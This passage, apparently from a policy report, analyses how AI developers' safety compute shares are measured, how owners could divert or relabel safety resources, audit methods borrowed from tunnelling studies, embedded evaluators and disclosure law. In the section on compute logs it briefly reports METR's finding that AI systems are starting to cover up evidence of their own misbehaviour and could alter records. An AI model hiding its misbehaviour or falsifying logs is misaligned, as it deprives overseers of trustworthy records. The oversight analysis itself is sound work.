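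Safety's share of research compute may understate its share of the research budget, because safety research may need less compute per dollar than capability research, which makes models more powerful. Suppose that capability teams spend 45 cents of each dollar on compute and safety teams spend 20 cents. A company that divided its research budget equally between them would report that safety received only 31% of its research compute. If a company reported 6%, safety would be getting almost 13% of its research budget. The 20 cents is a guess, and it is too low for safety projects that involve training large models.

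### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

The main published figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026), which estimates that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Infobae reported in *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) that this work included alignment, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

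The Indian Express reported that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which is why the company calls its figure conservative. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to exceed its limits and also easier to sell. If Anthropic had counted such work as safety, it would have reported a higher share without doing anything differently.

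The rule still requires someone to judge whether a project helps both aims equally or helps safety a little more, and a large project near the line could noticeably change the result. An owner who wanted a higher safety figure could push for such projects to be counted as safety. Anthropic counts ties as capability work, which makes its 6% less suspicious than a figure from a company that counted them as safety.

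A single week is also too small a sample to show whether safety is gaining or losing resources, or whether that week was typical. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute every week and other research uses 94, of which 40 belong to one large training run. When the run ends, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. A pause in training, like OpenAI's after the attack on Hugging Face, could raise a developer's safety share in the same way.

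Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly. A year of figures calculated the same way would be more informative than a single week's figure, because a falling share would then be hard to attribute to timing. Anthropic also plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the measurements, but outside access does not guarantee that the evidence will be public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

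### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic published a second figure of about 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety received about 6% of the compute for all AI research and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Infobae, Business Today and The Indian Express describe it the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research accounted for 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety spending.

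Mint's reading is probably correct. Most outlets that covered the announcement read it the same way, and EconoTimes published its different version five weeks later. Their agreement isn't conclusive, since news outlets often rely on the same few reports. EconoTimes' reading also has some basis. The outlet noted that Anthropic had discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to know the agents' current share before setting a limit.

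Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, gives a third version, putting "safety monitoring" at 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources. This seems to be a loose summary, because the 6% covers only research compute and includes safety work well beyond monitoring.

If Mint is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the total. Suppose it used 30%. AI-driven safety work would then take 3.6 of every 100 units of research compute, and other safety work would take 2.4 of the remaining 70, or 3.4%. The gap between 12% and 3.4% might exist only because people still direct the largest training runs, which add a great deal of capability compute to the research that AI doesn't drive. The 12% is therefore not evidence that a company does more for safety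 when it hands research over to AI.

### How one company can report three shares

A hypothetical company uses 250 units of compute, 100 of them for research. Of those 100, 6 are purely for safety and 4 serve safety and capability equally. Outside research, another 3 units are used to monitor the models that customers use. The company could truthfully report any of the shares in the table.

| What counts as safety | Stated total | Calculation | Safety share |
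|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety research | Research compute | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Pure and dual-purpose research | Research compute | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Pure research, dual-purpose research and monitoring | All compute | 13 / 250 | 5.2% |

The last rule includes the most safety work but gives the lowest share, because its total also includes the 150 units outside research. If the company switched from the first rule to the second, it could report that safety's share had risen by two-thirds without moving any chips to safety work. It could not fairly divide all 13 units by the 100 units of research, because those 100 units don't include the monitoring.

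The company-wide share can also fall while the research shares stay the same. Suppose compute outside research doubles from 150 to 300 units, monitoring doubles with it to 6 units, and research doesn't change. The company-wide share then falls from 5.2% to 4%, but the research shares don't move. A research share is better for finding out whether a safety team is losing chips to a capability team, while a company-wide share is more useful for judging how much of the company's growth an owner is putting into safety.

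Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule than Anthropic's. They want developers to publish their compute use regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and to count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all. If 2 of the example's 6 units of pure safety research made models slightly more capable, the first share in the table would fall to 4%. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

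Their sample disclosure, with invented numbers, gives 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. Customers use 21%, including 2% that the company later trains on, and 7% is idle. The other research is 5.9% of all research compute. Together with the classifiers, it makes up 8% of total compute, or 8.6% excluding idle chips. Even these figures are not strictly safety shares, because research that doesn't advance capabilities isn't necessarily about safety.

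Chips also differ in power, so Dean and Larsen would convert them to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. The conversion could change a safety team's measured share a lot. Florida alleges that OpenAI's safety researchers had to use older, less powerful chips. If a team has 10 of a company's 100 chips, but each is a third as powerful as the other 90, the team has 10% of the chips and 3.6% of the computing power.

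### What other developers disclose

No other leading developer appears to have published a share comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023 was about future compute, and its more recent figure of about 20% is the extra cost that monitoring adds to certain work.

OpenAI has been more open about the progress of its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Publishing it could help outsiders judge how quickly the danger is growing, but wouldn't show whether a company employs any safety researchers. In September 2026 OpenAI also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, which concern the results of safety work,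 not the resources behind it.

The Future of Life Institute compared the legal structures of eight developers for its safety index after OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation. The comparison shows which companies have a public-benefit purpose and which are ordinary for-profit businesses, but it does not give their safety budgets. The institute also quotes a Nevada rule that lets benefit corporations leave financial information out of the annual reports they file, so xAI might not have had to publish a safety budget even if it had remained a benefit corporation.

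Reuters found no figure for safety research spending in Anthropic's draft prospectus, although the document contained roughly 80 pages of risk factors. Investors therefore could not calculate safety's share of the budget.

### Estimates from outside

Some outsiders have tried to estimate the missing number. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* put Anthropic's safety and alignment costs at 5% to 8% of its total, or $400 million to $700 million a year, against 1% to 3% at competitors. But the table lists safety, talent and computing as separate costs. A safety researcher's salary could count as safety or talent, and the chips used for an experiment could count as safety or computing. Without a rule for dividing them, nobody can reproduce the 5% to 8%, so it is not usable as evidence. The comparison with competitors is no better, since none of them appears to publish a safety budget.

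An estimate that shows each step would let readers replace any they disagreed with. One could start from the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025, assume that two-thirds of it went to research, and apply the 6% from July 2026. That gives about $290 million of compute for safety. The whole safety research budget would then be about $650 million if compute makes up 45% of it, or about $1.5 billion if compute makes up 20%.

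The lower result falls inside EA Crux Project's range but doesn't confirm that range, because the calculation applies a share from one week in 2026 to costs from 2025, and the two-thirds figure is a guess. The calculation does show that Anthropic could narrow the range most by publishing the salaries of its safety staff. Outsiders would then no longer have to guess the ratio of compute costs to staff costs, which accounts for the entire gap between $650 million and $1.5 billion.

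Estimates of safety staff have similar problems. An outsider can count the people named on a company's safety papers or search professional profiles for job titles, but people who test unreleased models may publish nothing, and some authors spend most of their time on other work. The former OpenAI researcher who described the departures of 2024 had better information because he had worked with the people who left. But he counted only staff who worked on future AI, not current products, so his estimate doesn't cover all of OpenAI's safety staff.

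### Should developers have to spend a minimum share?

In a 2024 *Science* paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors urged major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. That target is a share of budget, so comparing it directly with Anthropic's 6% of compute would be misleading. If safety teams spend 20 cents of each dollar on compute and capability teams spend 45, a company that met the target would devote about 18% of its compute to safety, which is still three times Anthropic's figure.

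The most obvious objection is that companies would relabel existing work. The company in the table already spends 10% on safety if it counts dual-purpose research. It could reach a third by reclassifying another 23 units of ordinary research on reliability, which its customers want anyway. Its safety share would then be more than five times the original 6%, but the public would be no safer. A controlling owner who gains from spending money elsewhere has a particular reason to meet the target this way, because relabelling costs almost nothing.

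A spending target is also weak evidence of results. The pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring presumably cost very little next to a training run. A company could spend a hundred times as much on research that finds nothing. Managers who have to use up a quota of chips by the end of the year may prefer large, expensive experiments to careful work by a few people.

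The right amount to spend on safety also depends on the danger, which a fixed share of the research budget ignores. In the safety-budget model above, the best safety budget for the public is $4.61 billion. Spending a third of the research budget on safety would mean $2 billion at a company with a $6 billion research budget, which is too little, and $20 billion at one with a $60 billion budget, which is far too much. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but no single percentage could suit both companies unless the danger grew in proportion to their research budgets.

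Even so, a minimum has an advantage when nobody can vote the owner out. In the same model, an owner with a 10% stake who gains 10 cents for every dollar withheld from safety spends $1.61 billion instead of $2.30 billion. A binding minimum of $2.30 billion would prevent the cut, whatever the owner's motives. If it also applied to competitors, a cautious developer would have less to fear from a rival that skimped. Measuring results instead can make the company that looks hardest for problems appear the most dangerous, as Rose found with airline incidents. Spending figures avoid this because a company can't improve them by looking less hard.

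Other proposals would limit dangerous research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to safety and resilience or to spreading existing AI more widely. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% of compute goes to customers.

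An owner under financial pressure might accept such a limit more readily than a minimum for safety, because chips moved from research to serving customers start earning money at once. The cost comes later, when the company has a weaker new model to sell. But a developer could obey the limit by using all the chips freed from capability research to serve customers and giving none to its safety teams.

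Dean and Larsen's strict rule would make relabelling less rewarding, since dual-purpose work would always count towards the limit, but the company could still describe capability research as something else. They therefore suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had moved 23 units of reliability work into a safety category that originally held 10, about 21 of 30 projects drawn from that category would be reliability work, and readers could judge whether the label was accurate.

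## How auditors and researchers could detect diversion

Outsiders can rely on a developer's published safety share only if someone has checked it against other records. Checking is harder when a controlling owner has a reason to hide where resources went. Economists who studied India and China faced the same difficulty and looked for traces of tunnelling in ordinary company accounts.

### Profit shocks in Indian business groups

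In the 1990s, an Indian business family often controlled a dozen or more companies but owned a large part of only a few. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) worked out how profits would change if such a family tunnelled money to the companies where its stake was largest. Suppose a boom ought to raise a company's profits by 100 rupees. If the family owns little of the company, it moves some of the money out, and reported profits rise by only 75. Part of the missing 25 then appears in the profits of a company where the family owns more, even though nothing has changed in that company's own industry.

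The test requires data on each company's profits, assets, industry, group and ownership. For each year, Bertrand and colleagues predicted the profit a company would have made if it had done as well as its industry, by multiplying its assets by the average return on assets of the other companies in that industry. They then measured how closely the company's actual profits followed that prediction, and whether they also followed the predictions for the rest of its group. They compared each company with itself over time, so a company that was always inefficient wouldn't look like a victim of tunnelling.

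The study used about 18,600 yearly records from 1989 to 1999, of which 7,521 came from group companies. Families usually put relatives and friends on their boards, so the study used directors' shareholdings as a proxy for the family's stake.

| What tunnelling should lead to | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Group companies keep less of a boom in their industry than independent companies do | They kept 0.75 rupees of each extra rupee, against 1.05 |
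| Companies where the owner has a larger stake keep more | Each percentage point held by directors added 0.025 to 0.03 rupees |
| Companies gain from booms that affect the rest of their group | They gained 0.011 rupees for each rupee |
| They gain more if the boom affects companies where the owner's stake is small | They gained 0.016 rupees, against roughly zero if the stake was large |
| The gains go mostly to companies where the owner's stake is large | The company with the largest stake gained 0.020 rupees, and the others 0.012 |

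Bad management could explain why group companies gained less from a boom, but not why their sister companies then made more. If the companies were insuring each other against bad years, money would have moved in both directions, but it came almost entirely from companies where directors held few shares. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that about 61% of the missing money reappeared in other group companies in their data. The rest may have been lost in the transfers or gone to private companies outside the data.

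The evidence on where the money ended up is weaker. The difference between 0.020 and 0.012 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, and companies in the top third by directors' holdings gained no more than the rest. Bertrand and colleagues also couldn't see stakes that families held through other companies, though that would tend to hide a real pattern rather than create a false one. For auditors, the most practical finding is that the money seemed to move through one-off and miscellaneous items, while profits from ordinary operations showed no sign of tunnelling.

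*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) later disputed the result, arguing that the test ignores how companies compete. For example, an independent steelmaker with spare capacity might keep the whole gain from a boom, while a steelmaker in a group has to hire staff and build a plant first. The group company then reports a smaller rise in profits, though nobody has taken anything. After accounting for business strategy, the paper found that Indian groups were not tunnelling on average and were mostly well governed.

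Differences in strategy are a more plausible explanation for why some companies keep less of the profit from a boom than for why profits rise at a sister company in another industry. Still, the test's result depends so much on assumptions about strategy that it can't establish by itself that an owner took money.

### Loans to owners in China

Some owners take money much more openly. *Tunneling Through Inter-Corporate Loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2010) documented how controlling shareholders used loans to extract billions of renminbi from hundreds of listed Chinese companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans were on the companies' balance sheets, usually under "other receivables", so researchers didn't have to infer the transfers from profits.

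To use this method, an auditor needs a list of the company's loans to its owner and the owner's other companies, with interest rates and repayments. If a company with 1 billion renminbi in assets lends its owner 200 million without interest, when it could have earned 6%, it loses 12 million a year in interest and may never get the 200 million back. A loan balance that grows every year without repayments is strong evidence of tunnelling. An owner can hide the balance by repaying it just before the accounts close and borrowing again in January, so auditors should look at monthly balances. Money sent through a friendly third company is harder to trace.

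An auditor could look for the same kind of loan between an AI developer and its owner's other companies. But chips or engineers that the developer lends out for a few months may not appear on its balance sheet.

### Too few developers for the Indian test

A researcher who copied the Indian test might have five years of accounts from each of ten developers, or 50 yearly records instead of 18,600. The margin of error would be about 19 times as wide. Bertrand and colleagues measured the 0.30-rupee gap between group and independent companies with a standard error of 0.02. With 50 records, the standard error would be about 0.39, so the researcher could not distinguish even a gap as large as India's from chance.

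The accounts are also unsuitable for detecting diversion. Most controlling owners have only one AI developer and no sister company with separate accounts to compare it with. xAI was a separate company for less than three years. A developer that spends every extra dollar on chips will show no extra profit in a boom, which is an extreme case of the problem the critics found in India. If managers move chips from safety tests to a product, profits may even rise.

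Researchers therefore need detailed records from inside one company more than they need a few numbers from many.

### Comparing prices

To find out whether a developer overpays its owner's other companies, an auditor needs the contract, the quantities delivered and, for comparison, several similar deals between unrelated companies. Tax authorities make the same comparison when subsidiaries of a multinational trade with each other.

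Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips all year from a data centre its owner controls, at $2.60 per chip-hour. Unrelated customers pay between $1.90 and $2.30 for similar chips on similar terms. Over the year's 175.2 million chip-hours, the developer overpays by between $53 million and $123 million.

A high price alone does not prove tunnelling. The auditor also has to check that the owner has a larger stake in the data centre than in the developer, and whether the developer received something extra for the higher price, such as faster delivery.

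Price comparisons fail when there are no similar deals, and few companies rent out clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Price comparisons also can't show whether the developer needed what it bought, since it can pay a fair price for chips whose only purpose is to help the owner's data centre.

### Comparing promises with deliveries

Before anyone looks at the data, the auditor and the company should agree in writing on what counts towards a pledge, what total the percentage refers to and how much is due each year. Otherwise, people who already know the results can choose the definition that suits them. OpenAI's 20% pledge would fail at this stage because its wording allows several yearly schedules.

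Suppose a developer promised its safety teams 5,000 chip-years annually for four years but has supplied 4,500 in total after three years. It has delivered 30% of the 15,000 it owed by then, and it would have to supply 15,500 in the final year to keep its promise. The auditor can report this shortfall without knowing the managers' motives.

To explain the shortfall, the auditor needs records of who asked for chips, when, and what answer they received. If managers approved 35% of requests from safety researchers and 70% from other long-term research teams, scarcity alone would not explain the difference. The safety proposals might have been weaker, so someone would have to read a sample from each group. Approval rates can also mislead, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

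*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., 2026) suggests that AI companies record consequential decisions before acting on them, with the names of the people who made and challenged each one. A manager who refused a safety team's request for chips would then have to sign the refusal and give a reason at the time. An auditor could check that reason against the facts instead of relying on the manager's memory two years later.

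### Safety shares before a launch or after a shortfall

A researcher with a year of weekly figures for safety's share of research compute, all calculated by the same rule, could check whether safety loses chips when money or time is short. For example, safety might get 6% in ordinary weeks and 4% in the six weeks before a launch, while other long-term research drops from 10% to 9%. Safety would then have lost a third of its share, compared with a tenth for the other research.

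A single launch is weak evidence. If the safety share were equally likely to rise or fall before any launch, it would fall before five launches in a row about 3% of the time, and before at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Anthropic releases models often enough to reach five launches fairly soon, but it has published its safety share for only one week.

Testing may increase just before a launch, which could hide a cut in longer-term safety research, so researchers should count the two kinds of work separately. The company also chooses its launch dates and may wait until a safety project is finished. Safety's share of spending then falls because the work is done.

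A funding shortfall is a better test if its cause lies outside the company, like the credit crisis that Cohn and Wardlaw used to study workplace injuries. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it is unlikely to provide such a test soon. Even a clear drop in safety spending would show only that safety suffers when money is short. To show that the owner's small stake made the drop larger, researchers would have to compare many developers with different owners.

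### Reconciling a week of computing

Auditors can also check whether a company's compute records add up. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available in a 168-hour week. Its logs show the following use:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training | 9.0 million |
| Serving customers | 4.0 million |
| Safety | 0.8 million |
| Idle | 1.5 million |
| Total in the logs | 15.3 million |
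| Unexplained | 1.5 million (8.9%) |

The unexplained hours are equal to about 8,900 chips running all week, and are nearly twice the safety hours. Safety's share of all compute is 4.8% if none of the unexplained hours went to safety and 13.7% if all of them did. The company's safety share isn't reliable until the company has explained most of these hours.

Many gaps have dull causes, which other records can confirm. In this example, three sets of records account for most of the missing hours.

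| Record | What the auditor finds | Chip-hours explained | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tickets | 3,000 chips were broken all week | 504,000 | 996,000 |
| Installation records | 4,000 new chips started halfway through the week | 336,000 | 660,000 |
| Error reports | Some jobs crashed before the logs recorded them | 240,000 | 420,000 |

The last 420,000 chip-hours equal 2,500 chips running all week. The auditor can check the power meters to see whether the chips were busy, since a busy chip draws several times as much electricity as an idle one. If they were, the auditor should be able to identify the users from account and network records. A research team may have bypassed the normal scheduling system, in which case the auditor adds the hours to the right category.

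If the jobs came from another company the owner controls, the auditor should ask for the invoice. The use was an ordinary rental if that company paid a fair price and tunnelling if it paid nothing. At $3 per chip-hour, a year of this use would be worth about $66 million. The auditor must take the chip count from purchase records and suppliers' invoices, because an owner could leave a whole cluster out of the developer's own inventory.

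### Relabelled work

Auditors cannot detect relabeled work by checking that the logs add up to the correct total. If a manager logs 0.3 million hours of product training as safety, recorded safety hours rise from 0.8 million to 1.1 million and training hours fall from 9.0 million to 8.7 million, but the total remains 15.3 million.

A random sample of jobs, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, could reveal the false labels. About 27% of the hours labelled as safety are product work, so ten jobs sampled in proportion to their size would include at least one mislabelled job about 96% of the time. A reviewer would still have to recognise the mislabelled job, which is difficult when the work serves both safety and the product.

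An engineer can also check whether a training run was large enough to use the chip-hours assigned to it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 9 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.08 × 10^25 calculations. If each chip does 400 trillion calculations per second, the run takes 7.5 million chip-hours. A company that assigned 9.0 million chip-hours to this run would have to explain the other 1.5 million. The rule is less useful for reinforcement learning and for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

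Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a stricter check. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a detailed record of the run. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Shavit designed the method to enforce rules on large training runs, so it could confirm that a declared run took place but not whether an experiment was for safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can still make agreements.

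All of these checks depend on accurate logs, which AI systems as well as people might alter. According to METR's *Updates*, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems. If AI agents run many of a company's experiments, its compute records could be wrong even if no manager falsified them.

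### Financial auditors and cloud suppliers

Financial auditors read contracts, invoices and bank records, and they can reconcile records from different sources. But they mainly look for errors large enough to matter to investors. One common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which for Anthropic would be at least $340 million at its third-quarter pace. The $66 million in the example is far below that. Auditors usually examine deals with an owner more closely than their size alone would justify, but they don't normally check what a company's chips were used for.

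*Corporate Governance and Tunneling*, a study of Chinese companies, found less tunnelling where auditors had given a clean opinion and where outsiders sat on the board. Ownership by institutional investors did not prevent it. Good audits may have discouraged owners from taking money, or auditors may have refused a clean opinion because they noticed money was missing. In either case, the lack of a clean opinion is a useful warning.

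Cloud suppliers can confirm how many chips they provided to a customer and how long the chips ran, without reading the customer's data. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that governments use these suppliers as record keepers and verifiers. However, a supplier can't easily tell a safety experiment from a similar product experiment.

An auditor would have to combine records from all of Anthropic's suppliers to get a total. Several of these suppliers also own Anthropic stock, and SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so they are not neutral. If a developer runs its own data centres, no cloud supplier can confirm its figures.

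### Reports from insiders

Staff can explain things that records leave out. A log might show that an experiment stopped, but only the people involved may know that an executive cancelled it to free chips for a launch. The best evidence about OpenAI's Superalignment team came from people who knew its work rather than from published records.

An employee who reports diversion may have seen only part of what happened, or may have a grudge, so an investigator should look for other people who independently describe the same events and check the reported dates against the logs. Even an unproven report is useful if it names a particular week and cluster, because the investigator can search those records instead of a whole year's.

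Employees are less likely to come forward if they think they will be fired for it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If that fear is widespread, silence from OpenAI's staff is not evidence that its safety teams have enough resources.

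### Have the embedded evaluators started?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

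The four groups that OpenAI named on 16 November will get narrower access. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that nobody had yet announced when Apollo's work would begin.

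Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the research teams and can choose which staff the teams speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

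Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee would therefore have little chance of confidentially reporting that managers were withholding chips from a safety team.

### Who pays them, and can they see budgets?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while the nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, although a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Public accounts don't make clear who pays for Apollo's, Transluce's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI. TheZvi thought Goodfire's role looked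 a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors and other funders had committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it relies on developers for access but not for money. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that a concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

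Despite that worry, METR has publicly disagreed with a developer. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

The public terms don't make clear whether the evaluators may see budgets. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, but Reuters' account of the restrictions does not mention budgets or chip allocations. METR's access is based on that of Anthropic's risk teams, and whether those teams can see budgets isn't public. To monitor the 6% safety share, as Anthropic plans, embedded evaluators will need at least some compute records.

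OpenAI's assessors seem less likely to see budgets, since the company's list of internal resources quoted by ITPro does not include them. TheZvi pointed out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So even an assessor who saw how OpenAI divides its chips would not be assigned to compare the figures with the 20% pledge.

The teams are also small. A security consultant said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes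 that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A small team could still check one week of compute records thoroughly if it chose the week itself and the company couldn't predict which one.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Compute records can reveal a company's plans. If a competitor saw training rise from 5 million to 9 million chip-hours a week, it could guess that a new model was on the way. The company could reduce this risk by showing auditors the full records and publishing only percentages, after a delay of a few months.

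AI companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having lab staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Employees may be less candid with a company observer in the room, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make it harder to ensure that both count safety work the same way.

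Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. Attackers could use detailed records of a developer's clusters and accounts, so auditors should read those records on the company's premises instead of taking copies away.

The direct cost of the review is small. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing in the example is worth $2.6 billion a year, and five full-time reviewers who cost $500,000 each would add about 0.1%. Skilled evaluators are harder to come by than the money, however. If two of METR's six people at Anthropic spent their time reconciling chip records, a third of the team would no longer be studying the models. Accountants and a data-centre engineer could do most of the reconciling, while METR judged whether a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work had been labelled correctly.

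## What the law requires developers to disclose, and who can act on it

No law enacted by December 2026 appears to require an AI developer to publish its safety budget or the computing power it gives to safety work. Some rules would reveal a deal between a developer and another of its owner's companies. A few might reveal that a developer had cut its safety resources, but mostly to a regulator, and usually only if the developer had already made a written commitment.

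### What listed companies must tell investors

US securities law is strictest about deals with insiders. A listed company must disclose any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, large shareholder or one of their close relatives has a material interest. At $3 per chip-hour, $120,000 rents 1,000 chips for 40 hours, so chip rentals between a developer and its founder's other company would quickly pass the threshold. The developer has to disclose the amount but doesn't have to prove that the price was fair. The rule also doesn't cover a manager moving chips from safety tests to a product, because that isn't a transaction with a related party.

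Listed companies must also report results for each segment, meaning each part of the business that top managers review separately. A safety team wouldn't normally be a segment, since it brings in no revenue. But accounting rules now require companies to disclose significant expenses that the chief executive regularly sees as part of a segment's results. If Anthropic's internal accounts listed safety as a separate and significant cost, the company might have to publish the figure. A company could avoid this by not listing safety separately in those accounts.

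A prospectus must describe the material risks of buying the shares. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". A company can repeat a warning like this every year while halving its safety budget. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company's silence breaches the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Shareholders would therefore have a better case against a company that claimed to be raising safety spending while cutting it than against one that made the cuts and said nothing.

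Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its rules that a majority of directors be independent and that independent directors decide executive pay and board nominations. SpaceX intends to rely on such exemptions, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, and independent directors must review related-party transactions. The exemptions therefore weaken the check on Musk's pay, which has no reported AI safety target, more than the check on tunnelling through related-party transactions.

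It is unclear whether Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company. Nasdaq's test is based on votes for directors, and although the founders hold 50.1% of general votes, those votes don't apply to the four board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills.

### Reports to stockholders in a benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. At least every two years, such a company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts based on those standards. Because the board chooses the standards, it could measure progress by the number of safety papers, and the report can then look excellent even if the share of compute used for safety has halved. The company doesn't have to make the report public unless its charter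 or bylaws require it.

Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Going public therefore made Anthropic far easier to sue over its mission, since $2 million is about 24,100 shares at its offer price. At OpenAI, which was private, 2% was worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion.

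Such a lawsuit would still be difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A choice between two research programmes would usually meet that standard. People outside the company can't sue under this duty, even if a model might harm them.

### State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

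California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; the governor signed a final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

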